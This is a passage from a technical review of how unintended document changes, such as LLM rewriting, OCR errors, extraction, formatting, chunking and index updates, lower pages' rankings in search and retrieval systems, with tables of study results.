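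They then trained four models to tell such pairs apart. One version of each model learned from ordinary questions and answers. The other also learned from about 24,000 examples in which a small edit, such as adding a negation or swapping two roles, changed a sentence's meaning. The extra examples lowered nDCG@10 on a set of small retrieval tests for all four models.

| Model | Ordinary training | With meaning-changing edits | Change |
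|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

In return, the models became better at separating negated sentences and reversed spatial relations, but improved less clearly on swapped roles.

The experiment may overstate the trade-off. The extra examples used each original text as its own match, so they never included a harmless rewording. This may have taught the models to separate any two texts that differ, which would hurt retrieval and could make benign edits riskier. Both versions also trained for the same short time, typically about four minutes, so the second trained on fewer ordinary questions. Using paraphrases as the matches would show whether a model can learn to detect reversed meanings while ignoring harmless changes.

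Another option is to leave the retriever unchanged and check the meaning of its results afterwards. Ralev and colleagues compared every query token with every token in a candidate text and fed the resulting grid of similarities to a small transformer, which reliably identified the reversed sentences. A simpler method, which averages each query token's best match, improved the ranking but gave reversed sentences nearly the maximum score. A second stage can thus reject a page that contradicts the query's claim without making the retriever more sensitive to small edits.

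### Rewriting with a language model

Writers increasingly use language models to polish their text, which can change most of its sentences at once. Several studies have reported that neural retrievers rank machine-rewritten passages above the human originals, a pattern called source bias. This bias would tend to keep a polished page from losing rank, but two studies from 2026 suggest that it depends on the retriever's training.

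Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that contain both human passages and machine-written versions with the same meaning. They calculated each type's share of the top five places, counting higher places more, and subtracted the machine-written share from the human share. A value of −0.1 means that human passages had a weighted share of 45% and machine-written ones 55%.

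Five retrievers trained mainly on queries with labelled relevant passages each favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, with values from −0.01 to −0.34. Making the machine-written passages longer changed the size of this preference but not its direction. Results were mixed for general-purpose embedding models, which resemble current commercial ones more closely. GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on 12.

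In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) dispute that the preference is built into dense retrievers. They trained the same models on different data and tested them on mixed collections of human and rewritten passages. The table gives Contriever's nDCG, multiplied by 100, on one of these collections, NQ320K.

| Further training | Human text, nDCG@1 | Rewritten text, nDCG@1 | Human text, nDCG@5 | Rewritten text, nDCG@5 |
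|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 19.6 | 42.6 | 40.1 |
| MS MARCO | 25.9 | 32.5 | 51.9 | 55.4 |
| Human text from NQ320K | 41.7 | 14.6 | 59.8 | 42.7 |
| Rewritten text from NQ320K | 22.1 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 58.1 |

The preference switched between human and rewritten text depending on the training data. After training on MS MARCO, the four models tested favoured rewritten text at rank 1 in seven of eight cases. Two of the four retrieved very poorly after that training, so the results for the other two, Contriever and E5, are stronger evidence. On the other collection, SciFact, training on human text had mixed effects, so human training data does not always produce a preference for human text.

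The cause is less clear. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the preference to retrievers scoring predictable text too highly, since language models tend to write such text. Xion and Nejdl tested this by measuring how predictable each passage was to the retriever itself. The more predictable version scored higher in only about half of the pairs, as expected by chance, and in 42% for one model. Huang and colleagues found a link over 57.6 million query-document pairs, but with correlations between −0.02 and −0.03, predictability explains only about a tenth of a percent of the variation in scores. They suggest that passages labelled relevant in training data differ from others in style as well as content, and that retrievers learn to score that style higher.

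These experiments put both versions of a passage in the same collection, so a tiny difference in score can decide which ranks first. In practice, an author who polishes a page replaces the old version, and the new one competes with other pages instead. The gap for Contriever after MS MARCO training narrows from 6.6 points at nDCG@1 to 3.5 at nDCG@5, which suggests that part of the preference comes from which of two near-identical texts ranks first. A page could also drop in the rankings without being edited if a retriever scores polished text higher and the owners of competing pages polish theirs.

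For word-based retrieval, the main risk is that rewriting replaces the words people search for. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) describes documents that Llama 3 rephrased one at a time, without seeing any queries. The documents' average length stayed stable, so BM25's length correction should change little. But replacing a query word with a synonym lowers its count just as a typo does, and a writer who hasn't seen the queries can't tell which substitutions matter.

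Some of this rewriting isn't benign. Across its three studies, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that language models significantly changed the meaning of people's writing. If a polished page no longer makes the claim a searcher was looking for, it should rank lower, even though the author only wanted smoother sentences.

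## Noise from scanning, page extraction and indexing

A document can also fall in the rankings when nobody has edited it. Before a retriever scores a page, programs may read its text from a scan, strip out menus and adverts, cut the rest into chunks and store them in an index. An error at any of these steps can change the text the retriever scores or prevent the retriever from finding the document. A change to this software can affect a whole collection at once, whereas typos made by hand affect one page at a time.

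### Scanned documents

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of a page into text. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how OCR affects retrieval, using 8,561 page images from textbooks, contracts, newspapers and other documents, and 8,498 questions about them. Annotators corrected the text of every page to provide a clean version for comparison. BM25 and the dense retriever BGE-M3 each returned two chunks per question. The table gives the average percentage of the relevant source text that those chunks contained, for questions about different parts of a page.

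| Source of the text | Plain text | Tables | Formulas | Charts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by people | 81.2 | 69.6 | 74.8 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.6 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 38.2 | 59.2 |
| Marker | 75.2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 19.7 | 56.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 68.2 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 45.1 | 55.8 |
| MinerU | 67.7 | 48.5 | 51.1 | 16.5 | 50.1 |
| GOT | 62.1 | 41.0 | 48.7 | 17.4 | 45.4 |
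| Nougat | 59.1 | 32.7 | 44.2 | 11.3 | 40.9 |

For plain text, the best OCR system lowered the score by 7% and the worst by 27%. The losses on charts were much larger, mainly because several of these systems can't convert charts to text, so a text retriever can't find the numbers in them.

Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of error by adding watermarks, stains and distorted letters to the page images until a second person could no longer tell them from naturally damaged ones. They then ran three OCR systems on the images. At the most severe level, where the source text for more than 60% of the questions contained noticeable errors, the scores of most retrievers and language models fell by nearly half. BGE-M3's scores fell about as consistently as BM25's, so matching by meaning gave no clear protection.

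These figures overstate how often the retriever misses the right passage. The score measures how much of the correct source text appears in the retrieved chunks, so a misread passage lowers it even if the retriever returned the right chunk. The halved score therefore reflects both passages the retriever missed and passages it found that contained errors.

OCR has improved since these tests, but it still makes serious mistakes. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for programs that convert document pages into text and tables. A single critical error, such as a changed amount, lowers a page's score by at least ten points. The best program scored 90.1 out of 100.

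### When better OCR seems not to matter

By contrast, Tanaka, Hasegawa and Nishida (2026), in *CMDR*, conclude that OCR quality had only a limited effect in their tests and that most errors came from scoring each page without its context. They tested searches for the right page within documents averaging 184 pages, using 800 queries that require information from other pages. When they replaced text from Tesseract, an older OCR program, with text from the newer GOT-OCR2.0, nDCG@5 (multiplied by 100) barely changed for the dense retriever BGE, from 29.8 to 30.0. With NV-Embed-v2, it rose from 28.0 to 29.2.

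Tanaka and colleagues' comparison doesn't include clean text, so it can't show how much both OCR programs hurt retrieval. The two programs may miss many of the same things. GOT also did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests, coming fifth out of six systems. Tanaka and colleagues blame unreadable charts, tables and figures for part of the gap between text retrievers and those that work from page images.

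The stable averages also hide individual losses. The published recall figures match whole numbers of queries if each query has one relevant page. On that assumption, BGE ranked the right page in the top five for the following numbers of queries.

| Type of query | Queries | Tesseract text | GOT-OCR2.0 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text continues across pages | 168 | 94 | 99 |
| Reference explained on another page | 181 | 51 | 52 |
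| Table or other structure spans pages | 204 | 83 | 86 |
| Several facts to combine | 247 | 109 | 96 |

Replacing one OCR program with another can push relevant pages out of the top five results even when average recall stays the same. Average Recall@5 over the four types was 42.2% with both Tesseract and GOT-OCR2.0. But among queries that combine several facts, at least 13 of the 109 pages found with Tesseract's text (about 12%) dropped out of the top five with GOT-OCR2.0's. Over all four types, at least 4% of the pages dropped out with BGE, and at least 4% with NV-Embed-v2. The true rates are probably higher, because pages entering the top five offset some of those leaving it.

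### Scattered errors and clustered errors

Search quality depends on how many recognition errors there are and where they fall. Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, measured this on Greek papyri, using handwritten text recognition (HTR), the handwriting counterpart of OCR. They took scholarly editions and changed, inserted or deleted letters at random until the text had an exact character error rate, the number of these edits divided by the number of letters. They then searched 5,961 documents with 2,534 queries. Recall@20 here is the number of relevant documents in the top 20 divided by the number that could have been there.

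The most robust method ranked documents by how few letter changes would turn some part of the text into the query. Its recall was 0.92 at an error rate of 5%, 0.68 at 20% and 0.51 at 30%. BM25 found everything in clean text, but its recall fell to 0.29 at a 30% error rate.

BM25's fall came partly from the way Repushko and Chepel had tuned it. Papyri have no spaces between words, so BM25 had to match sequences of letters, and tuning on clean text favoured sequences of six. If errors fall at random at a rate c, a sequence of n letters survives with a probability of about

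(1 − c)ⁿ

At an error rate of 30%, about 12% of six-letter sequences survive, compared with 34% of three-letter ones. Longer sequences distinguish clean texts better but are more likely to contain an error. The 0.29 therefore doesn't apply directly to BM25 on modern text, where BM25 usually matches words, but it shows that settings chosen on clean documents can make a retriever fragile on scanned ones.

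The same formula gives a rough idea of the risk in ordinary scans. At an error rate of 1%, a page that contains a five-letter query word only once has a 5% chance of losing it. If the word occurs three times, the chance that errors damage all three is about 1 in 8,000. That chance rises to about 1 in 90 at an error rate of 5%, and to nearly 1 in 3 at 20%.

Repushko and Chepel then compared these artificial errors with real ones. They ran their own recognition program on images of 373 papyri it had never processed, and the median error rate was 22%. For each papyrus, they also made artificial versions with the same number of errors. The table gives results for 1,073 queries that searched for individual lines.

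| Search method and measure | Clean text | Real errors | Scattered artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Recall@20 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Fewest letter changes, Recall@20 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Shared three-letter sequences, Recall@20 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Exact match, F1 (combines precision and recall) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Real errors did less damage than artificial ones with every method in the table. Three quarters of the real errors were next to another error, and a quarter came in runs of five or more. Because of this clustering, 60% of four-letter sequences survived the real errors, compared with 37% for the artificial ones. The comparison leaves out lines that the program missed or couldn't read well enough to match to the edition, a median of 11% per papyrus, so an actual search would lose more.

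This is another reason to expect ordinary noise to do less harm than SAGE reported, since deleting every tenth character spreads the damage over as many words as possible. But if real errors cluster in the only sentence that answers a query, that query may still fail to retrieve the page.

### Removing menus and adverts

On web pages, an extractor must separate the main text from menus, adverts and other surrounding material. It can mistakenly keep some of that material or delete part of the article. In *Web2Text*, Vogels, Ganea and Eickhoff (2018) compared seven extractors on a test set of 148 pages, then ran 50 test queries on 733 million web pages processed by each extractor. The table gives the share of main-text blocks that each extractor kept, the share of kept blocks that were main text, and nDCG with a word-based retrieval model.

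| Extractor | Main text kept | Kept blocks that are main text | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pages) | – | – | 0.459 |
| Web2Text | 90% | 87% | 0.578 |
| CRF | 81% | 88% | 0.543 |
| Boilerpipe, default setting | 74% | 89% | 0.462 |
| BTE | 84% | 76% | 0.435 |
| Boilerpipe, article setting | 50% | 89% | 0.433 |
| Unfluff | 51% | 90% | 0.428 |
| Boilerpipe, largest block only | 33% | 93% | 0.417 |

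The two most accurate extractors clearly improved the search results. Four others gave worse results than the raw pages did, which Vogels and colleagues attribute to the deletion of relevant text. This explanation fits three of the four. The fourth, BTE, kept more of the main text than the successful CRF did, so its problem was more likely the boilerplate it left in.

Retrieval losses were small on average. The extractor that deleted two thirds of the main-text blocks lowered nDCG by 9%, and none of the losses was statistically significant. That extractor kept the largest blocks, and other parts of a page often contain the query words too. But a page that lost its only relevant paragraph would no longer match that query.

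A redesign could cause such a deletion without changing a word of the article. Web2Text classifies each block using 128 features, including its HTML tag, its position in the page's code and the share of links around it. Moving a paragraph into a sidebar or surrounding it with links changes several of these features, so the extractor may then classify it as boilerplate. Vogels and colleagues tested each page in only one layout, so their results don't show how often this happens.

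### Answers that disappear from pages that remain

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of lost answers in *PIXELRAG*. They built a retriever that searches screenshots of about 7 million Wikipedia articles and compared it with one that searches text extracted from the same articles. For 158 of 946 factual questions, the screenshot search put the answer in its top three results but the text search did not. The reverse happened for 55 questions.

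In 67 of the 158 cases, no chunk with the answer appeared even in the text search's top 100. Wang and colleagues attribute these cases to extraction. In one example, the extractor turned a table of statistics from the 2010 Champions League final into a row of empty separators, which removed the number of shots on target. The estimate that extraction hid the answer to about 7% of questions is rough, because some of the 67 answers may have been in the index but ranked below 100, and because Wang and colleagues had trained the screenshot model further on screenshots.

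In the other 91 cases, the text search found the answer but ranked it too low. Often the article's infobox, a panel of key facts, ranked above it. For a question about the death of Salvador Dalí's mother, the first result was the infobox from Dalí's own article, while the paragraph with her date of death ranked 12th. On screen, a border separates an infobox from the rest of the article, but extraction turns it into a dense list of names and facts that resembles many queries about the article's subject.

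The choice of extractor also mattered. When the answer was in a table, the relevant chunk was in the top three for 23.8% of 282 questions with the general extractor Trafilatura, but for only 5.0% with mwparserfromhell, a program made for Wikipedia. Switching from Trafilatura to mwparserfromhell would therefore remove at least 53 of 67 such chunks from the top three, an exit rate of at least 79%. The share of questions with the right article in the top three fell only from 77.4% to 74.2%, so an operator who checks only whether the right pages still appear would miss most of this loss.

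### Differences in formatting

Some processing steps change only a text's formatting. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding or removing spaces, bold marks and italic marks, and by converting tables and formulas between formats. Retrieval hardly changed for questions about plain text, but BGE-M3's score fell by up to 12.7% for questions about tables, formulas and charts. Zhang and colleagues excluded the added formatting from the comparison with the source text, so this loss reflects retrieval more closely than the figures for recognition errors do. Some of the loss may still come from the extra characters, which take up room in a chunk and can push part of a table into the next one.

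Zhang and colleagues also found that retrieval worked less well on tables in HTML than on the same tables in Markdown or LaTeX, which are more compact. A software update that writes tables in HTML instead of Markdown could therefore lower their rank without changing any values.

HTML tags don't always hurt retrieval, though. Wang and colleagues compared retrieval from Wikipedia articles indexed with their tags against retrieval from the same articles as plain text extracted by Trafilatura. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of the top three chunks came from the right article.

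| Set of questions | Plain text | HTML |
|---|---|---|
| NQ (general questions) | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| NQ-Tables (answers in tables) | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| EVQA (questions about images) | 6.4% | 1.5% |

HTML worked about as well as plain text on the first two sets but worse on the others. The HTML version also split articles at section headings and table rows instead of at a fixed length, and better chunk boundaries may have made up for some harm from the tags. The researchers had also removed navigation boxes and reference lists, so the result doesn't show that a retriever can cope with all the extra material on a raw page.

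The HTML tags did more harm after retrieval. The language model that reads the search results answered 55.9% of the NQ questions correctly when the chunks were plain text, but only 26.5% when they were HTML. A page can therefore stay in the search results but become much less useful to an AI system.

Doulcet and colleagues' *ParseBench-2* provides a wider range of formatting changes to test. It includes 90 kinds of variation that leave the information intact, such as writing 1,250 as 1250, using different tags for the same table or adding extra HTML markup. A conversion program's score should not fall because of them. The benchmark scores these programs, not retrieval, so it doesn't show whether the variations change a page's rank. Some probably do, because a word-based retriever that doesn't standardise numbers will treat "1,250" and "1250" as different terms. A page that switches from one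 to the other will no longer match the number in queries that use the old form.

### Clutter that outranks relevant text

A document can drop out of the results even if its text and score don't change. If it ranks r-th and m new documents score higher, it leaves the top k when r + m is greater than k. One such new document is enough to push out the document at rank k.

In *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that meaningless fragments can do this. They studied searches of past conversations, which chatbots use to recall what a user told them. They left the relevant conversations unchanged and added short items such as "How can I assist you today?", error logs and pieces of system code until these made up 5% of the collection. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding.

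| Added items | nDCG@5 | Average rank of the highest added item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.362 | – |
| Greetings | 0.223 | 1.6 |
| System prompts | 0.234 | 1.8 |
| Confirmations ("Got it.") | 0.243 | 1.9 |
| Fragments of structured data (JSON) | 0.249 | 2.0 |
| Metadata headers | 0.275 | 2.8 |
| Error logs | 0.300 | 4.1 |

Greetings lowered nDCG@5 by 38%, and a greeting usually ranked first or second. This drop doesn't show how many relevant conversations fell out of the top five, because when a query has only one relevant conversation, moving it from first place to second lowers nDCG by 37%.

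The problem was much smaller for GTE and Stella, two other families of embedding models, and Contriever and E5 were largely unaffected. For Qwen3-Embedding, adding a short instruction describing the search task to each query removed most of the damage. The next table shows this in nDCG@5 on another set of conversations, with ten messages stored together as one item.

| Size of Qwen3-Embedding | No instruction: clean | No instruction: clutter added | With instruction: clean | With instruction: clutter added |
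|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.564 | 0.563 | 0.572 | 0.572 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.373 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.403 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.437 | 0.391 | 0.493 | 0.492 |

When each item held a single message, clutter made no difference to any of the three models, even without the instruction. Storing ten messages together improved results on clean collections but made the two larger models vulnerable to clutter. An embedding of ten messages may match a specific query less closely, which would make it easier for a greeting to outrank it.

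Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned to prefer such phrases from training text written by a language model, but they could not test this. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B also ranked Gupta's meaningless strings highly. Together, these results suggest that short standalone items may be a particular weakness of this family of models.

An index could fill up with such fragments by accident, for example if a chatbot stored every message as a separate item or a faulty extractor saved the same error message for thousands of pages. The effect may be smaller in practice than in the experiment, because the list of greetings contains only seven sentences, and a system that removes duplicates would keep one copy of each.

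### Chunk boundaries that move

With fixed-size chunks, a small insertion also affects unedited text, as in the earlier example of a 30-token notice. The risk to a particular answer depends on how long that answer is.

Suppose chunks of K tokens don't overlap and an answer of L tokens can begin anywhere in a chunk with equal probability. A boundary then cuts through the answer in (L − 1) / K of cases. If someone inserts s tokens above it, and s is small compared with K, the probability that an answer goes from whole to cut is

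min(s, L − 1) / K

For an answer of 50 tokens and chunks of 512, adding a 30-token notice splits about 6% of answers that were whole and rejoins about as many that were split. With a 100-token notice, both figures rise to about 10%. Average retrieval quality should therefore barely change, even though up to a tenth of the answers are worse off.

Search may still find an answer that is split between two chunks, since either half may match the query. Berntson's figures suggest that most split answers are still found, and overlap between chunks prevents many of the splits.

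Wang and colleagues' HTML index started a new chunk at every section heading, so an insertion could move chunk boundaries only as far as the next heading. When the index split a long table, it repeated the header row in each chunk so that the values kept their column names. But splitting at headings depends on the page's markup. A redesign that turns headings into ordinary bold text would remove those boundaries and could rearrange chunks throughout the page.

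### Documents that no search can reach

Large systems rarely compare a query with every embedding. They use approximate search, which is faster but can miss documents that would score highly. Wang and colleagues' HTML index, for example, sorted embeddings into 4,096 groups and searched only 128 of them for each query, so it could not return a document from any other group, whatever its score.

A more serious failure can occur in HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), a widely used index that links each embedding to a limited number of others nearby. A search starts at an entry point and follows links towards the query. The links run in one direction, so a document can link to its neighbours without any of them linking back. No search can then reach that document unless it is the entry point.

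In *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) showed how ordinary updates can make documents unreachable. Suppose only document A links to document B, and someone deletes A. When a new document takes A's place in the index, the program chooses new links for A's former neighbours. If none of these links leads to B, B becomes unreachable, even though its text, its embedding and its similarity to every query are unchanged.

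The researchers repeatedly deleted random items and put them back. They used standard image datasets, but HNSW handles text embeddings the same way. The last column below is calculated from the number of items they replaced.

| Collection | Items | Dimensions | Unreachable at the end | Average replacements per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 1,000,000 | 128 | 3–4% | 150 |
| GIST | 1,000,000 | 960 | 3–4% | 2 |
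| ImageNet | 2,340,373 | 150 | 2–3% | 0.9 |

GIST needed about one seventy-fifth as many replacements per item as SIFT to reach the same level. The cause is unclear because the collections differ in several ways and the researchers used different index settings. A busy index of text embeddings might reach that level within weeks or only after years.

On SIFT, recall fell by about 3%, roughly in line with the share of unreachable items. Most items were almost unaffected, but a few could not be found at all. Searching more thoroughly did not help, because no path led to them. At that rate, an index of a million documents would contain 30,000 that vector search can't return for any query. Ordinary tests can miss the problem because they use too few queries to cover the collection. The standard query sets for GIST and ImageNet contain only 1,000 and 200 queries, so Xiao and colleagues used every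 item as a query.

The SIFT experiment may overstate how quickly unreachable items build up, because the researchers never deleted and reinserted an item that was already unreachable. In practice, editing an unreachable page would give it a new place in the index and probably make it reachable again. An unreachable page that nobody edited would stay hidden until the operator rebuilt the index or a later update linked to it.

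Xiao and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is an update method called MN-RU, which repairs only the links of items that had links both to and from the deleted one. It was two to four times as fast as the standard method, and its best versions left fewer items unreachable, but the number still grew. The second remedy is a backup index. The program finds every item it can reach through the main index, puts the rest in a second index and sends each query to both. In the test, it rebuilt the backup after every 40,000 replacements, so an item that became unreachable in between stayed hidden until the next rebuild. Completely rebuilding the main index also restores the links, but it takes more computing time and can interrupt the service. Systems that also run a word-based search already have some protection, because that search uses a separate index.

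## What live search systems and changing pages show

In a laboratory test, researchers can keep the search system, the other documents and the queries fixed, so any change in rank comes from the altered text. On a live search engine, all three can change in the same week. If a page disappears from the results a few days after an edit, the cause may be the edit, an update to the engine, a better page on a rival site or a change in what people search for.

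A page can also drop in the search rankings without being edited. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) describes search in a growing collection of scientific papers. For all 100 training queries with dated relevant papers, the newest relevant paper was from before March 2025, so updating the index between March and May mostly added papers that competed with the relevant ones.

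### Google, Bing and invisible characters

Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, avoided some of these problems by publishing their own test pages. They took 100 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and put eight versions of each online, one normal and seven with unusual characters throughout. They then searched Google and Bing for each article's normal title, limiting the results to one type of alteration at a time. They counted a page as hidden if it was missing from the first ten results. They also tested Elasticsearch, a widely used open-source search program, on all 224,219 Simple English Wikipedia articles.

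The table shows how much more often each engine hid the altered pages than the normal ones, in percentage points.

| Alteration | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space between all letters | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Zero-width non-joiner between all letters | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| Zero-width joiner between all letters | 2 | 98 | 99 |
| Look-alike letters throughout | 100 | 98 | 99 |
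| Text stored backwards but displayed normally | 100 | 77 | 99 |

Google and Bing missed most of the altered pages even when searching only about 100 articles, so they probably failed to match the title at all. Google handled the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, which are commonly used in emoji and in languages such as Persian. These results date from 2023, and the researchers warned the companies before publishing them, so the engines may behave differently now.

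An accident would rarely alter every letter on a page. Google may treat a zero-width space as a word boundary, in which case it read each letter on these pages as a separate word. A single stray zero-width space would then split only one word and leave the rest of the page searchable.

Boucher and colleagues tested smaller numbers of characters, but in queries instead of pages. Adding nine zero-width spaces to a question removed about 68% of Google's usual results. Nine look-alike letters removed about 77%, and nine joiners only about 2%. Nine characters would affect a long page far less than a short question.

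The paper describes pages with damage similar to stray characters that don't look like attacks, but it doesn't say whether stray characters hide pages by accident. Some of the altered queries repeatedly brought up pages whose text had broken into fragments. One was a NASA document about aerosols with a faulty PDF, which appeared in Bing's results for 59 different queries. Others had titles with spaces or hyphens between the letters. Live indexes therefore contain badly damaged text from ordinary sources. The researchers didn't search for the NASA document with normal queries, which would have shown whether the damage also hid it from the people looking for it.

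A page can also disappear from search results even though its own text is intact. When the researchers searched all eight versions together, Google sometimes left out the normal version of an article when the query was the article's own title. They suspect that Google treated it as a duplicate of the versions with joiners and non-joiners and showed only one of the three.

### A web collection that changes every month

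LongEval is a shared test in which research teams run their retrievers on successive snapshots of the same collection. Its web data come from Qwant, a French search engine, and include pages, users' queries and relevance labels estimated from clicks. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) compares results for March, May and August 2023. The table gives nDCG@10 for four of the retrievers, which the teams did not retrain between snapshots.

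| System | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 |
| BM25 with a boost for pages clicked in earlier months | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 |
| Best system in August (team RISE) | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 |
| Multilingual dense retriever | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.073 |

Almost half of the systems improved between March and May, but all except the multilingual dense retriever got worse between March and August. BM25 lost 10%, RISE's system 22% and the boosted version of BM25 29%. The order of the systems stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between March and August. *Still Fresh?* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.978, between two snapshots of software documentation.

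Edits to the pages probably did not cause most of these losses. The queries and the click-based labels also changed from month to month, and scores fell for very different systems, which suggests that the August test was harder for all of them.

Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2024), in *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections*, came closer to isolating the effect of changing documents. Using earlier LongEval snapshots, they kept five retrieval systems, the queries and the relevance labels fixed, and let only the collection change. Over the first interval, about one month, 12.5% of the pages changed in length, 1.2% of the old pages disappeared, and new pages equal to 2.6% of the collection appeared.

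These changes rearranged the rankings considerably. Rank-biased overlap, the measure used earlier for the student competition, equals 1 when two rankings are identical, and it was between 0.54 and 0.59 for the five systems. It falls when pages swap places as well as when they leave the results, so an overlap of 0.59 doesn't mean that 41% of the pages left. A query's nDCG typically changed by between 0.13 and 0.17 (root mean square).

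A comparison with TripClick, a collection of medical papers, gives weak evidence that edits contributed. Keller and colleagues added 92% more documents to TripClick without editing or deleting any, and BM25's overlap was 0.58. Its overlap on LongEval was almost the same, 0.59, though far fewer documents there were new. But the two collections differ in many other ways. The LongEval pages were also machine translations from French, so a small edit to the original could have led to a larger change in the translation.

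The analysis doesn't separate edited pages from new and deleted ones. A researcher could do this with the same data by putting the July versions of the edited pages into the June collection and changing nothing else. Even then, many of the edits would not be benign. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Query Rewriting to Use Historical Relevance Feedback*, compared versions of LongEval pages across six dates over 14 months. About 40% of the pairs were identical, and around 50% had a similarity below 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, where earlier work treated pages above 0.82 as near-duplicates. Only about a tenth of the pairs therefore had small changes. In the paper's examples, a page about bird songs stays relevant when its count rises from 311 to 312, but a page about bird-song ringtones stops being relevant when it turns into one about chart music.

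LongEval's labels also make accidental suppression hard to detect. If an edit pushed a useful page out of Qwant's results, users could not click on it there, so the next month's labels would probably not count it as relevant, even if it still was.

A search engine that uses past clicks could also keep a page in the results after a harmless edit lowers its text score. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues raised the BM25 scores of pages that users had clicked for the same query in earlier snapshots, however much the pages had changed since. This increased nDCG@10 from 0.155 to 0.355 in July 2022 and from 0.134 to 0.271 in August 2023. However, a search engine using this method could also keep showing a page whose useful content is gone.

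### Rewriting pages for AI search

In AI search, an edit can affect whether the engine retrieves a page and whether the language model then cites it. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) expresses this as

P(cited) = P(visible) × P(cited | visible)

where a page is visible if the retriever passes it to the language model. Accidental suppression concerns the first factor, but many experiments measure only the second.

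In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested the second factor on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. They gave a language model a fixed set of documents for each query, rewrote one of them and recorded whether the model cited it earlier or later than before. Two of the rewriting methods, improving a text's fluency and simplifying its language, resemble ordinary editing. The table gives the average number of places gained, and negative numbers are losses.

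| Documents | Fluency, GPT-4o mini | Fluency, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Simpler language, GPT-4o mini | Simpler language, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail products | +0.06 | −0.48 | +0.03 | −0.43 |
| Video games | +0.07 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| Books | +0.07 | −0.37 | +0.01 | −0.32 |
| Web pages | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| News | −0.01 | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Debates | +0.32 | +0.18 | +0.04 | +0.01 |

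Most of the averages are close to zero, and Puerto and colleagues report significant improvements in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and document type. But individual documents moved more than the averages suggest. When they added a summary to the start of retail product descriptions, 61.0% of the products kept their place, 26.2% moved up and 12.8% moved down. Some of this movement may be chance, because a language model can order its citations differently each time it answers the same question.

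The losses with Claude 3.5 Haiku are harder to dismiss. For retail products and books, they are four to eight standard errors below zero, assuming each query contributed one rewritten document. The researchers tested only for improvements, so their significance test couldn't detect these losses. With this model, every rewriting method lowered the average rank of retail products, by 0.29 to 0.82 places, so the cause may be something the rewrites had in common rather than fluency or simple language in particular.

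A document's position in the list given to the language model mattered much more than its wording. Moving a retail product to the top of that list gained it an average of 2.77 places with GPT-4o mini. An edit that lowers a page's retrieval rank can therefore also lower the page's place in an AI answer, even if the page stays in the results.

*C-SEO Bench* and *From Experience to Skill* (2026) both keep retrieval fixed. The second compares an original page with its rewritten version in an otherwise identical list. Fixing retrieval isolates the effect of the wording, but it also means that no page can drop out of the list.

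Studies that include retrieval find larger effects. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports results from SAGEO Arena, a test by Kim and colleagues with 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. Rewriting only the body text of pages to make AI systems cite them more often reduced the pages' presence in the top 20 by about 9%, their presence in the top 10 after reranking by 16%, and their citations by 6%.

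This is some of the closest evidence that well-meant rewriting can hide pages. The edits were meant to make the pages more visible, so the losses were unintended. Rewriting a page for style could plausibly cause similar losses, though probably smaller ones if the edits are lighter. The 9% is a net figure, so the exit rate may have been higher.

Rewriting can also help retrieval. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, an AI agent looked for reasons a page was not cited and rewrote the page to address them. In one setting with BM25, the share of pages that were among the ten passed to the language model rose from 51.7% to 67.4%, and the share cited rose from 43.6% to 59.8%. Rewriting can therefore move many pages above or below the cutoff, depending on what it changes.

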